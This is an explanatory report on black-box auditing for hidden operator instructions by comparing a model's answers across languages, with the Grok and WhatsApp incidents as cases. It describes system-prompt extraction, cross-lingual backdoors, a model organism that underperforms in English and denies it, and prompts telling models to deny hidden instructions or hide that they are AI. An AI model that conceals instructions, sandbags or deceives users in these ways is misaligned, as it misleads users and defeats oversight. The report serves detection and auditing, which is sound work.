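# Using a model's inconsistent behaviour across languages to detect hidden operator instructions

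## Hidden operator instructions and how outsiders can test for them

A language model is a program that responds to text with more text. Most people use one inside a product, such as a chatbot app, a search assistant or a phone company's support chat. The company or person that deploys the model in the product is called the operator, or deployer. Operators steer a model mainly through a system prompt, which is text that their software places before the conversation and users don't normally see. Most of these instructions are routine, such as setting a tone or keeping a bank's assistant on the subject of banking. A hidden operator instruction is an undisclosed instruction in the system prompt that changes what the product tells its users, for example by making the model skip certain sources or not mention a right to complain.

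A developer or operator can also give a model a hidden objective by training an undisclosed aim into its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. A hidden objective that favours a particular person or organisation is a secret loyalty, the subject of *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026).

Outsiders who suspect hidden operator instructions usually have only black-box access, meaning they can send prompts and read the answers but cannot inspect the model's weights or internal activity. A test that stays within those limits is called a black-box audit. One way to run such an audit is to ask the same questions in several languages and compare the answers, though many things besides a hidden instruction can make them differ.

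### From question to answer

Several rounds of training shape a model's answers. Developers first pretrain the model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. The model picks up any slant in those documents, including slants that differ between languages. Developers then train it on example conversations and ratings of its answers, which turns it into an assistant with habits in its tone, its refusals and its handling of sensitive subjects. Some operators add their own training.

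The system prompt comes next, and it can be long. *AISPA* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a review of system prompts from commercial products, found that their average length grew from about 9,000 characters in 2024 to over 30,000 in 2025. The operator's software may also give the model search results or pages from the company's own files, which can contain instructions too. To an outsider, those instructions work like an extension of the system prompt. Many products also run filters, separate programs that check the user's message before the model receives it, or the answer before the user does, and can block or replace either.

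Users usually see only their own message and the final answer. They don't see the training data or rating rules, and they see the system prompt only if the operator publishes it or somebody extracts it. They can notice a filter only when a canned refusal appears, and even then the model itself may have produced the refusal. Open-weight models are a partial exception, since anyone can download the weights and run them without the provider's system prompt or filters.

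### Grok in 2025

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, develops the chatbot Grok and also operates it on the social network X, so it controls every layer. Twice in the first half of 2025 it had to disown a change to Grok's system prompt.

In February, users found a line in Grok's instructions for handling search results: "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Jackson (2025), in *Grok AI Blocks Responses Claiming Trump and Musk “Spread Misinformation”*, reported that a user had simply asked the chatbot to print all the instructions it followed when sourcing an answer about the biggest spreader of disinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, confirmed the change. According to Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, Babuschkin said that an employee who had come from OpenAI added the line without asking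 anyone for confirmation, that Musk had no part in it, and that the company reverted it once people pointed it out. Babuschkin also wrote, in a post that the Latin Times (2025) reproduced, that xAI deliberately leaves its system prompts unprotected so that users can see them. Without that policy, the line might have lasted much longer.

The May episode was more noticeable. On May 14 Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa, a theme close to Musk's own posts, in reply to questions about baseball, video games and the renaming of a streaming service. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that Aric Toler, a New York Times reporter, documented the behaviour first and that two news outlets then confirmed it. xAI explained the behaviour nearly two days after the change. In a statement quoted in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking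 About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), the company said that an "unauthorized modification" at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". It also said that the change had bypassed its code review, and promised additional checks, a round-the-clock monitoring team, and publication of Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub.

Neither discovery involved a statistical audit. Newsday (2025) reported the nearest thing to one. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sent Grok a photo from a dog show with the question "is this true?" and got a paragraph about white genocide. Chatbot answers normally vary, but Grok's kept making nearly identical points whatever people asked, so she concluded that someone must have hard-coded them. As in an audit, she compared the model's behaviour with what she would expect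 if nobody had interfered. She didn't need a planned sample or a comparison model because whoever wrote the instruction had botched it, as she also guessed, and the response came up far more often than intended. A competent version would have surfaced only when someone asked about South Africa, where a slanted answer looks much like an ordinary one.

In April, after the February incident, tests found that Grok still did not repeat its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation on X, although xAI maintained that the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected another layer, such as further training of the model on xAI's servers. A routine model update could also explain the result, and nobody outside the company could tell which it was. Publishing the system prompt shows what that prompt contains, but does not reveal changes in other layers.

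In *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported that xAI changed Grok's instructions in July so that it would assume media viewpoints are biased, and that users complained its answers had shifted to the right. By November, Grok was insisting that Musk was fitter than LeBron James. In *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, Uren (2025) found this hilarious but wrote that it raised doubts about Grok's answers where Musk's interests are at stake. Most audits would start with output like this, which looks slanted but whose cause outsiders can't see.

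### When secrecy harms users

A private system prompt does not by itself indicate wrongdoing by the operator. *PromptKeeper* (2024), which proposes a defence against system prompt extraction, says operators commonly use these prompts to set tone, answer structure, limits on scope, regulatory compliance and safety rules. Lin and colleagues want far more scrutiny of system prompts but accept that secrecy is partly legitimate. It protects a product against people who craft messages to override its instructions, and it keeps design choices from competitors. Secrecy becomes a problem when an instruction works against the person reading the answer.

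One case from October 2026 involved both kinds of secrecy. Dan Saltman of the privacy-software company Redact read all 545 pages that WhatsApp's help centre links to. He found 102 blocks of text, spread across 80 of those pages, that WhatsApp had written for an AI and that never appeared on screen. Saltman (2026) acknowledges in *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator* that most were harmless, but two were not. The first concerned people who could not delete their account because they had lost their phone or number: "Do not recommend contacting any Data Protection Authority, regulator, or supervisory authority." The second barred the AI from citing privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR once a user mentioned a lawyer, a court or legal action, even if the user had raised those laws. Yet WhatsApp's own privacy policy for Europe states that users have the right to complain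 to a regulator.

WhatsApp told the magazine WIRED that the notes were instructions for its support chatbot, that a bug had exposed them, and that it wants its bots "not to offer legal advice". WIRED's journalists confirmed the text by checking archived copies of the pages, according to InternetUA's *Скандальний злив коду* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. WhatsApp's defence is partly reasonable, since a support bot shouldn't improvise legal opinions. But naming the regulator is hardly legal advice, and a locked-out user who never hears of one loses a real option for getting help.

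The second note also shows that auditors can miss a conditional instruction if their questions don't trigger it. Someone who asked the bot a hundred polite questions about privacy without mentioning a lawyer would not have triggered this one. Saltman found it by reading the page text, without having to question the bot.

AISPA is the best available count of operator instructions that work against users. Lin and colleagues took the system prompts of 88 commercial AI products from six public repositories of leaked or disclosed prompts. A language model proposed passages that seemed to protect users or work against them, six trained annotators screened the proposals, and a passage counted as problematic only if all three experts agreed. Of 2,420 labelled entries, 2,346 were protective and 74 were problematic, but 34 of the 88 products (38.6%) had at least one problematic entry. One prompt contained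 the line "NEVER say you are an AI language model or an assistant." Another required the model to work a user's personal information into its answers subtly and without explanation.

The 38.6% figure overstates the problem that concerns an auditor of hidden instructions. The most common category, found in 18.2% of products, was interference with user agency. A recurring pattern there was coding assistants and autonomous agents carrying out planned actions without asking for confirmation, which may be bad design but does not slant what people read. Instructions that undermine truthfulness are closer to the auditor's concern, and they appeared in 14.8% of products (13 of 88). The reviewers also set aside 29 passages from 15 products as grey areas, including instructions to avoid "woke" answers and never to suggest ending a conversation.

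Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is biased towards products whose prompts leak. An operator with something to hide has more reason than most to protect its prompt, so the worst cases may be missing. Leaked prompts are also hard to confirm as authentic and current, although 50 of the 88 had a counterpart for the same product in another repository, and 22 of those matched by more than 70%. Lin and colleagues would like developers to submit system prompts confidentially to independent auditors. Where that doesn't happen, outsiders have to rely on leaked prompts and the model's behaviour.

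### The same question in two languages

Asking the model for its instructions, as the X user did in February, often works. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) planted a secret in the system prompt of each of 363 catalogued models and extracted it from 296. Counting four later models, 170 of the 300 successes involved a switch into a language other than English, most often French. These figures cover only successes, so they don't establish that French works better than English. The experimenters also knew what they were looking for, whereas an auditor who doesn't know the prompt can't easily tell whether the model has revealed it or made one up. The maintainers of the repositories behind AISPA deal with this by repeating the extraction in separate sessions and checking that they get the same text.

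Operators can also defend against extraction. When PromptKeeper detects a leak in an answer, it has the model write a new one. In *AuditBench* (2026), a benchmark built from models with known hidden behaviours, one of the prompts for generating data instructs the model to deny having hidden instructions and to offer believable alternative explanations if users notice a pattern. An operator could write the same instructions. Extraction doesn't help against an aim that was trained into the model's weights.

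An operator cannot suppress an instruction's effect on the answers, because an instruction that never changes an answer achieves nothing. Outsiders can therefore look for hidden instructions by asking the same question in two languages and checking whether the answers differ systematically. A single difference could be chance, since a chatbot can answer an identical prompt differently from one minute to the next. But suppose a support bot names the data regulator in nine out of ten answers to a question in German, and in none of ten answers to the same question in English. Chance is a poor explanation for that. Something that depends on the language is causing the difference, and an instruction that the model follows more strictly in English would have this effect.

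Inconsistent behaviour across languages can point to a hidden instruction, but it can also have many other causes, including cultural defaults and gaps in the model's knowledge. A model may mention data regulators more often in German, for example, because its German training documents do. Resck (2026) and two co-authors describe a model whose system prompt, known from the start, gave it a British persona. When asked about literature, it answered with Shakespeare in English and Cervantes in Spanish, because the language of the question had overridden the persona. *Rowen* (2024), a system for reducing factual errors, treats disagreement between languages as a sign that the model lacks the knowledge to answer, and looks the facts up when it occurs.

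An auditor starts with a null hypothesis, the assumption that nothing of interest is going on, and tests whether the data justify rejecting it. A useful null hypothesis here is that answers on the suspect topic differ between languages no more than the model's answers ordinarily do. The stricter hypothesis that answers do not differ at all is false even for honest models, so an auditor with enough queries would reject it every time. A false positive is a result that flags a product with no hidden instruction. Power is the probability that the test detects an effect of a given size when the effect exists, so a clean result from a low-power test is only weak evidence that there is no hidden instruction.

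A hypothetical example with ordinary numbers shows how much false positives matter. A test with 80% power and a 5% false positive rate is run on 1,000 products. If 150 of them carry a hidden instruction, close to AISPA's share for truthfulness, the test flags 120 of those and about 43 products without one, so roughly three flags in four are right. If only 10 products carry one, the test flags 8 of those and about 50 others, so about six flags in seven are wrong, which is too many to justify accusing a named company.

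No published study appears to have measured these rates for the language comparison by testing it on models with planted hidden system prompts. *Cross-Lingual Prompt Steerability* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared how known system prompts perform across languages, but to find prompts that work accurately and robustly in all of them, not to detect hidden ones. *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) scored a black-box detection test against known system prompts, including Grok 4's, but the test compared batches of answers over time rather than across languages. To measure the rates, researchers could give a slanted instruction to some copies of a model and a harmless one to the rest, ask all of them the same questions in several languages, and count how often differences between languages identify the copies with the slanted instruction.

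## Why a hidden instruction may act more strongly in some languages

Comparing answers across languages can detect a hidden instruction only if the instruction changes answers more in one language than in another. Suppose a support bot serves English, Hungarian and German speakers, and its system prompt forbids it to name the data regulator. Without that instruction, the bot would name the regulator every time a locked-out user asked where to complain. If it obeys the instruction 90% of the time in English and German but only 60% of the time in Hungarian, it names the regulator in 10% of the English and German answers and 40% of the Hungarian ones.

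| Pair of languages | Answers that name the regulator | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| English and Hungarian | 10% and 40% | 30 points |
| Hungarian and German | 40% and 10% | 30 points |
| English and German | 10% and 10% | None |

An auditor who compared English and German would see no gap, although the bot fails to mention the regulator to nine in ten people who ask in either language. The other two pairs show a gap, but it is smaller than the instruction's effect. The instruction lowers the English figure by 90 points, yet English and Hungarian differ by only 30, because most Hungarian speakers get the slanted answer too.

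Let *b* be the share of answers that would name the regulator without the instruction, and *o* the share of those cases in which the model obeys the instruction. The auditor then sees the regulator named in *b* × (1 − *o*) of answers. If *b* is the same in two languages, the gap between them is *b* times the difference in obedience, so a bot that would name the regulator only half the time shows a gap of 15 points instead of 30. If *b* differs, the gap can disappear. For example, if the bot would name the regulator in only 25% of Hungarian answers without the instruction, the auditor sees it named in 25% × 40% = 10% of them, the same as in the other two languages.

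A model that shows no gap between languages may still have a hidden instruction, because an instruction that acts equally in every language produces no gap, however badly it distorts the answers.

A hidden instruction could act more strongly in some languages for three reasons. A model may follow a system prompt less closely when the user writes in a different language from the prompt. Behaviour that a developer trains in one language may not carry over to others. Finally, a particular language may be the trigger for the behaviour.

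### A system prompt in one language and a user in another

An operator that serves several countries can write a single system prompt and rely on the model to apply it in all of them. Zhang and colleagues measured how this affects accuracy and consistency across languages. They built 1,000 system prompts by randomly combining components such as a role, a writing style or advice to reason step by step. They tested three small open-weight models on questions about academic subjects, mathematics and moral judgement in English, Chinese, Spanish, French and Hindi, with the system prompt either in English or in the language of the question. Matching the prompt to the question's language raised average accuracy only from 50.3% to 51.0%, and the share of questions that got the same answer in all five languages only from 26.5% to 26.8%.

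Accuracy is a poor measure of obedience, because a model told to act like a mathematician can get a sum right whether or not it plays the part. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how often the models followed the system prompt, which is what matters for an instruction to keep quiet about something. Their result is therefore only weak evidence against the gap between languages that an auditor hopes to find.

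*Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court uses language models to translate and summarise rulings, and some models refuse when a criminal case describes violence or sexual abuse. The researchers gave one such model, Llama 3.3 70B, system prompts in French, German, Italian or English that explained the court setting. A one-sentence prompt that identified the court halved the refusal rate. Refusals fell further when the system prompt was in the same language as the request, which is the direction the mechanism predicts. But the comparison rests on 500 requests, each run once per system prompt, and the researchers want a larger analysis before anyone relies on it.

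For the obedience of individual instructions, the most detailed data come from Mason (2026), in *Imperative Interference*. He took the system prompt of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, and had a model translate it into Mandarin, French and Spanish. He then sent 22 English test messages, each of which checked one instruction, to four models. Scores run from 0 to 1:

| Model | English prompt | Mandarin | French | Spanish |
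|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Three of the four models did best when the system prompt was in English, the user's language, though the difference was small for DeepSeek V3. Mistral did worst with the matching prompt, so an auditor can't assume that a hidden instruction always acts most strongly in the language of the system prompt.

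Scores on individual instructions can differ between languages much more than the averages do. One instruction was not to use the to-do-list tool while saving code changes. Haiku scored 1.00 on it in English and 0.00 in Mandarin, and Gemini did the reverse. These differences matter more to an auditor than the averages, because an auditor usually suspects one specific instruction.

Mason attributes the differences to commands carrying different force in different languages. When he rewrote the to-do-list rule as a plain statement of which tools were disabled, the variation between languages fell by 81%, and Haiku's Mandarin score rose from 0.00 to 1.00. Gemini didn't improve. The other instructions in the prompt also seem to matter. Removing any one of them lowered Haiku's overall score in English, while removing most of them raised it in Spanish. If this holds more widely, the size of a gap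 between languages depends partly on wording that the auditor never sees.

The experiment ran only three trials per message, and for some messages the model graded its own answer. Translation also caused some of the failures. The Spanish version turned the name of the Explore tool into an ordinary verb, and Haiku's score for using that tool fell from 1.00 to 0.22. An auditor, by contrast, changes only the user's language and keeps the system prompt fixed. Mason's figures show that obedience to a single instruction can depend heavily on language, but an auditor can't use them to estimate how large a gap to expect.

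Benchmarks that test how well models follow instructions in the user's own message also give a rough idea of the languages in which models obey least. *IFMTBench* (2026) gave models the same translation tasks with instructions in seven languages, and the average model's instruction-following score differed by about 0.05 between its best and worst language. *XIFBench* (2025), which covers six languages from English to Swahili, found that performance varied notably with the amount of training text available in a language. In *IndicIFEval* (2026), which tests 14 Indic languages, scores in Hindi were closest to those in English. The Aya family of multilingual models scored more than 0.40 lower than in English in most languages with little training text.

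A hidden instruction might have less effect in languages where the model follows instructions poorly. But the model probably makes more mistakes of every kind in those languages, so different behaviour in one of them is weak evidence of a hidden instruction.

The effect of language should also depend on how firmly the model holds to the instruction, because an instruction it almost always obeys has little room to vary. Hidden instructions often conflict with what the user wants, and some models handle such conflicts badly. In *Who is In Charge?*, Zeng (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B a system prompt and a user message with contradictory requirements, such as different answer lengths, and measured how much each contributed to the first word of the answer. The system prompt contributed at least as much as the user message in only 6.5% of cases. Zeng did not compare user languages, and this is a small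 model from 2024. But in a model that usually gives the system prompt less weight than the user message, the user's language could plausibly affect whether it follows a hidden instruction.

None of these studies compared the same political or commercial questions with and without an added instruction. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) made a similar comparison using political identities. It gave several models a questionnaire in English, Spanish and French, first neutrally and then with a prompt that assigned one of five Argentine identities, such as Peronist or libertarian. Under neutral prompting, Qwen-2.5 showed no clear shift between languages. With an assigned identity, it showed clear shifts between Spanish and English under two of the five, and under four when French was included. Mistral Large showed clear shifts under neutral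 prompting that disappeared once it was assigned an identity. An instruction can therefore create or remove a gap between languages, and an auditor who looks only for unusually large gaps will miss the cases where it removes one.

### Trained behaviour that spreads or stays behind

When developers or operators train a behaviour into a model, they may use examples in only one or two languages. The behaviour may then appear in other languages to varying degrees, or not at all. Much of the evidence on this comes from research on backdoors, hidden behaviours that a model shows only under a particular condition, such as when the user's message contains a set phrase.

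In *TUBA*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors through training in one or two languages and tested them in twelve. The behaviours included refusing reasonable requests and promoting a brand. Success rates passed 90% in more than seven of the twelve languages across various scenarios. In the open-weight model BLOOM, the backdoors spread least to German, Russian, Japanese, Korean and Thai, which the researchers attribute to the absence of these languages from its pretraining data. In GPT-4o, a stronger model, results barely differed between languages. Refusals trained only in French appeared in 99.5% of cases on average, and those trained only in Chinese in 99.7%.

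The behaviour spread almost perfectly across languages even when the trigger was a topic (sport) or a person (Barack Obama). Triggers like these resemble a hidden objective about a particular politician or company much more than a set phrase does. The results are from 2024, but they suggest that trained behaviour will differ less between languages as models get better at connecting them.

Other models behaved very differently. For the X-BAT tests in *Char-mander Buse mBackdoor!*, Beniwal, Panda and Singh (2025) trained three models to label harmless text as toxic when a certain word appeared. They trained in one language at a time and tested in six. The average success rates were 71.6% for Gemma 7B, 18.4% for Llama 3.1 8B and 13.5% for Aya Expanse 8B. These averages include the training language, where the behaviour naturally works best. Without it, the rates are about 66%, 11% and 1%, so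 in Aya the behaviour hardly spread to other languages.

The training language mattered as well. Gemma trained in English showed the behaviour in 83% to 100% of tests in each of the other languages. Gemma trained in Hindi showed it in 87% of Hindi tests and under 2% elsewhere. Llama trained in English showed it in 45% of tests in German, 36% in Portuguese and 3% in Hindi. An auditor who doesn't know which model a product uses, or which language its developer trained in, can't predict which of these patterns to expect.

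Backdoors of this kind are artificial, and a hidden political slant would more likely affect answers all the time. Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, tested this kind of slant by training two models towards more left-wing or more right-wing views, using only English party manifestos. They then asked the models in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian whether they agreed with statements from European voting advice tools. The models' opinions shifted almost uniformly in all five languages.

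This is the best evidence that a trained slant can be invisible to a comparison between languages. If an operator did the same thing secretly, an auditor could compare English with German, French with Italian, and every other pair, and find almost nothing. Weeber and colleagues tested only related languages with plenty of training text, so a comparison with Hindi or Swahili might still have shown a difference.

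Refusals also seem to depend on the language. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) reports that languages covered by a model's safety training share an internal signal for refusing, but finds no usable signal in Bashkir or Tajik. A model trained to decline certain questions might therefore do so equally in German and Chinese, but less consistently in languages that its safety training neglected.

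Removing knowledge may leave more of a trace than adding a slant. Someone who wanted an assistant to know nothing about a scandal could use unlearning, which trains a model to forget particular facts. *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) found that forgetting mostly stays in the language where it was applied, with some transfer between similar languages such as English and French. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) found a similar pattern on a much larger scale, across 174 language and script combinations. Removing facts in one language left more than 80% of the other ways of getting them less thoroughly blocked. A user could often still get the information by asking, or requesting the answer, in another language.

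Not every result agrees. *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) found that, with one unlearning method, unlearning in English or Japanese removed almost all access to the knowledge in every language tested, while unlearning in Arabic left some of it accessible in the other languages. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) suggests that forgetting spreads because different languages share internal representations of the same facts, and damaging those representations affects all of them. In tests on Llama 3, Mixtral and Aya 23, *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) found that forgetting often carries over between closely related languages but can weaken considerably across languages and scripts.

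The method used to remove knowledge probably explains part of the disagreement. *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* attributes much of the strongest forgetting to broad damage, in which the model loses knowledge it was supposed to keep. Such a model might show no gap between languages on the scandal, but it would also perform unusually poorly on related subjects. More careful removal is more likely to leave the facts available in another language, and an auditor is more likely to find them in a distant language with a different script than in one closely related to the language used for the removal.

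### Language as the switch

An operator can quite easily make a hidden instruction depend on the user's language by writing a system prompt that applies a rule only to people who write in, say, Turkish. *BadLingual* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) showed that a model can also be trained to give biased or wrong answers in one chosen language while answering normally in the rest. Across 15 languages, the behaviour in most cases appeared more than 90% of the time on the task used in training.

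The basic version was much less reliable on other tasks, averaging 37.6% over six of them. A second version, designed to generalise, did better. For one Llama model with French as the condition, the basic version produced the planted answer on 97% of the everyday-knowledge questions it was trained on, 74% of questions from a science test and only 6% of questions about how physical objects work. An auditor testing in the right language could therefore still miss the behaviour by asking the wrong kind of question.

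Language may be a convenient condition for a hidden instruction because models already track it internally. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied the reverse case, in which a planted phrase switches a model's output from English to French or German. They identified the ten internal components most involved in the planted switch and the ten most involved in ordinary language choice. Three to six components were on both lists, depending on the model and language. Whether harmful behaviour reuses existing components in the same way is still unknown.

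The UK AI Security Institute has published a model organism, a model that researchers have given a known hidden behaviour, which auditors could practise on. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes it as answering mathematics questions wrongly in English and correctly in Spanish, and denying that it underperforms when asked. *Did you lie?* (2026), where the model originated, specifies that it should deny the behaviour in English but admit it to anyone who asks in Spanish, on the grounds that Spanish speakers are trustworthy.

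This model is supposed to underperform on school mathematics only in English, so comparing its English results with those in any other language should expose the problem, while comparing Spanish with French would reveal nothing. The affected language is easier to miss in a product that supports fifty languages and misbehaves in one, because an auditor who tests five at random has a one in ten chance of including it.

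When the auditor includes the right language, the result is easier to interpret than a gap in a language the model handles badly. The model's answers in that language differ sharply from its answers in all the others on one subject, but are otherwise competent. Causes other than a hidden instruction, such as state censorship of Chinese-language training data, can also produce this pattern.

### What each cause would look like

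| Cause | Expected pattern across languages | Can a comparison between languages see it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model follows the system prompt less closely in some languages | Uneven effect, often strongest in the prompt's own language, with exceptions | Yes, if the chosen languages differ enough in obedience |
| Trained behaviour stays near its training language | Strong in one or a few languages, weak or absent elsewhere | Yes, if the auditor tests an affected and an unaffected language |
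| Trained behaviour spreads to every language | About equal everywhere | No |
| The user's language switches the behaviour on | Present in one language or group of languages, absent in the rest | Yes, if the auditor includes that language and asks the right kind of question |
| The model follows the system prompt equally in every language | About equal everywhere | No |
| No hidden influence | Ordinary differences between languages | A gap may appear anyway |

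Testing more languages improves the auditor's chance of detecting an instruction whose effect varies between languages. It doesn't help when the effect is equal in every language, which the auditor can detect only by comparing the product with something outside it. For example, the auditor could put the same questions to a reference model, one not thought to share the suspected instruction. If the reference model named the regulator in every German answer and the invented support bot named it in only one of ten, the auditor would see the 90-point effect that comparing English with German missed.

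## How far answers differ between languages when nothing is hidden

Before an auditor can treat a difference between a model's answers in two languages as suspicious, they need to know how large the ordinary differences are and what causes them.

### Innocent causes of a gap

Differences in training data are especially easy to mistake for a hidden instruction, because they can slant answers on one political subject in one language. Governments that control their press put a lot of favourable text in their own language on the web, and so into the training data. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which collected 118 million state media articles, found that state media makes up as much as 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur.

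Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, traced how China's state media affects models. In an open collection of training text, they matched 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents to material that the Chinese state had scripted or curated, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. They also gave Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model, extra training on state-scripted news. After only 6,400 articles, almost 80% of its answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's answers.

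The slant also spread to other languages, most strongly to traditional Chinese and Japanese. Waight and colleagues link this to tokenization, the splitting of text into the words and word fragments that a model processes, because both languages share many tokens with simplified Chinese. Tokenization can also distort measurements, since the same sentence may take many more tokens in one language than in another. This mainly affects researchers who score the probability a model gives to a text, and matters less to an auditor who reads finished answers.

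Weaker ability in languages with little training text can also change a model's tone. English makes up about 42.6% of Common Crawl, a web archive that developers often use for training, and Swahili about 0.01%. Zhang, Njuguna and Feng (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 4,900 unfinished sentences about social groups in both languages. When Gemini completed a sentence with a stereotype, its tone was neutral 19.8% of the time in English and 40.1% in Swahili. The researchers suspect that Gemini is less fluent in Swahili and so writes more blandly. An auditor could easily mistake this blandness for the effect of an instruction to stay neutral. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) repeatedly sampled factual answers from four open-weight models and found that these answers were also systematically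 unstable across languages.

Uneven safety training can look even more like a hidden instruction. Although the sentences were harmless, GPT-5.2 refused to complete 169 of the English ones and none of the Swahili ones, and 104 of the refusals concerned race or ethnicity. Someone who saw only these results might conclude that OpenAI had told the model to avoid discussing race with English speakers. Zhang, Njuguna and Feng instead suggest that the model learned to react to certain English words because developers do most of their safety training in English, but they couldn't inspect the model to confirm this.

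Translation errors can change the question the model is answering. Native speakers who checked the Swahili sentences found awkward English phrasing, wrong tenses and mistranslated group names, such as a literal translation of "mixed-race" instead of the usual word, *chotara*. Scoring can introduce errors too. The researchers used another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to classify the completions. In a separate check on social media posts, its accuracy at spotting signs of stress was 90.3% in English and 82.3% in Swahili.

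Some questions have different sensible answers in different languages. For example, a support bot might name a data regulator in its German answers but not in its English ones. This may be because the English answers are written for Americans, and the United States has no general data protection authority.

Names and wording can make such cultural differences look deeper than they are. In *Beyond Surface Cues*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write stories and news reports in English, French and Chinese. They extracted cultural details, such as places and foods, and trained a classifier to identify which language each came from. It was right 99% of the time on the original text, 72% after translation into English and 56% once they also masked names. Guessing would give 33%. So if an auditor shows that a program can distinguish a product's German answers from its English ones,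 that is very little evidence that the answers differ in substance.

### Measuring the noise floor

The noise floor is how much answers differ when a question is reworded within one language. Suppose the support bot names the regulator in 60% of answers to an English question, and in 64%, 55% and 61% of answers to three rewordings of it. The rewordings differ from the original by 4, 5 and 1 points, so the noise floor is about 3 points. If the bot names the regulator in 62% of German answers, the 2-point gap is no larger than rewording produces. If it does so in 75% of them, the 15-point gap needs another explanation.

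Kumar (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, measured a noise floor in detail for research on bias. Researchers often compare a model's stereotype scores across languages and read a lower score as less bias, and Kumar wanted to know how much of the difference was noise. He tested ten open-weight models, each with 7 to 11 billion parameters, in English and seven other languages. He used plain text with no system prompt, so no operator instruction could have affected the results.

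He used 362 English test items: 200 from the StereoSet benchmark, 125 from the BBQ benchmark, and 37 that he wrote. Each has a short context and two continuations, one that fits a stereotype and one that goes against it. One context describes an elderly woman trying to set up a smartphone. In the stereotyped continuation she needs constant help, and in the other she manages alone with an online guide. The model's score for an item is *s* / (*s* + *c*), where *s* and *c* are the geometric means of the per-token probabilities it gives to the stereotyped and counter-stereotyped continuations. A score of 0.5 means no preference, and a higher score means the model favours the stereotype.

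Google Translate produced the versions in the other seven languages. Kumar kept 2,497 of the 2,534 translations and removed the 37 whose two continuations had become identical, often because the language doesn't mark gender in its pronouns.

To set the noise floor, he translated every English item into German, Finnish or Japanese and back, which changed the wording but mostly kept the meaning. He scored these rewordings the same way as the translations. For each model, he took the absolute difference between its average score on the original items and its average score on each set of rewordings, then averaged the three differences. The typical result was about 0.008.

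The floor depends on how much the rewording changes the text. Translating the text into German and back left 28% of the text fields unchanged and gave a typical difference of only 0.002, compared with 0.010 for Japanese. An auditor who changes only a word or two will set the floor too low, and ordinary gaps between languages will then look suspicious.

The floor also depends on the number of questions. Rewording changed individual scores with a standard deviation σ of about 0.20, but most of these changes cancelled out in the average. If the changes are pure noise, the average of *n* of them will typically lie about σ√(2/(π*n*)) from zero. For 360 questions this is 0.008, about the floor Kumar found. For 40 questions it would be 0.025, nearly as large as the biggest average gap he found between languages.

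Kumar then used a sign-flip permutation test to check whether each gap could be due to chance. For each combination of model and language, he calculated how much each item's score changed from English. If the language made no difference, each change would be equally likely to be positive or negative. He therefore flipped the signs at random, recalculated the average change, and repeated this 20,000 times. If the random averages are rarely as large as the real one, chance is a poor explanation. Some of the 70 combinations would pass by luck, so he applied a correction designed to keep false discoveries to about 5% of the results that pass.

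| Language | Average drop below the English score | Models whose drop passed the test |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.007 | 0 of 10 |
| French | 0.017 | 1 of 10 |
| Chinese | 0.019 | 3 of 10 |
| Arabic | 0.020 | 5 of 10 |
| Korean | 0.026 | 5 of 10 |
| Swahili | 0.029 | 6 of 10 |
| Hindi | 0.030 | 8 of 10 |

The average English score was 0.536, and every model scored lower in every other language. Of the 70 drops, 28 remained significant after the correction. None of the 30 comparisons between original and reworded English was significant on the same test, so the test does not flag every change in wording. It misses many small shifts, so some of the other 42 drops may also be real.

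The 28 results are not independent evidence, because all ten models received the same translations and one odd translation could affect all of them. Kumar therefore averaged the changes across models and tested each language by item. The drop was still clearly larger in Hindi, Korean and Swahili than in reworded English. Arabic, Chinese and French were borderline, and Spanish showed no detectable difference. Most of the drop came from the StereoSet items, so these results may not hold for other kinds of questions.

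Other experiments suggest that changing the language usually matters more than rewording. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (Sun, Mei and colleagues, 2026) examined the reasoning that two models wrote for questions they had answered correctly. For 272 of 337 questions, the reasoning differed less between two English wordings than it did, on average, between English and six other languages. In *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026), the model GLM-4.5-Air answered 70 questions correctly in all 11 English wordings, but none in all 31 translations. This comparison is partly unfair, because a model has more chances to fail with 31 versions than with 11.

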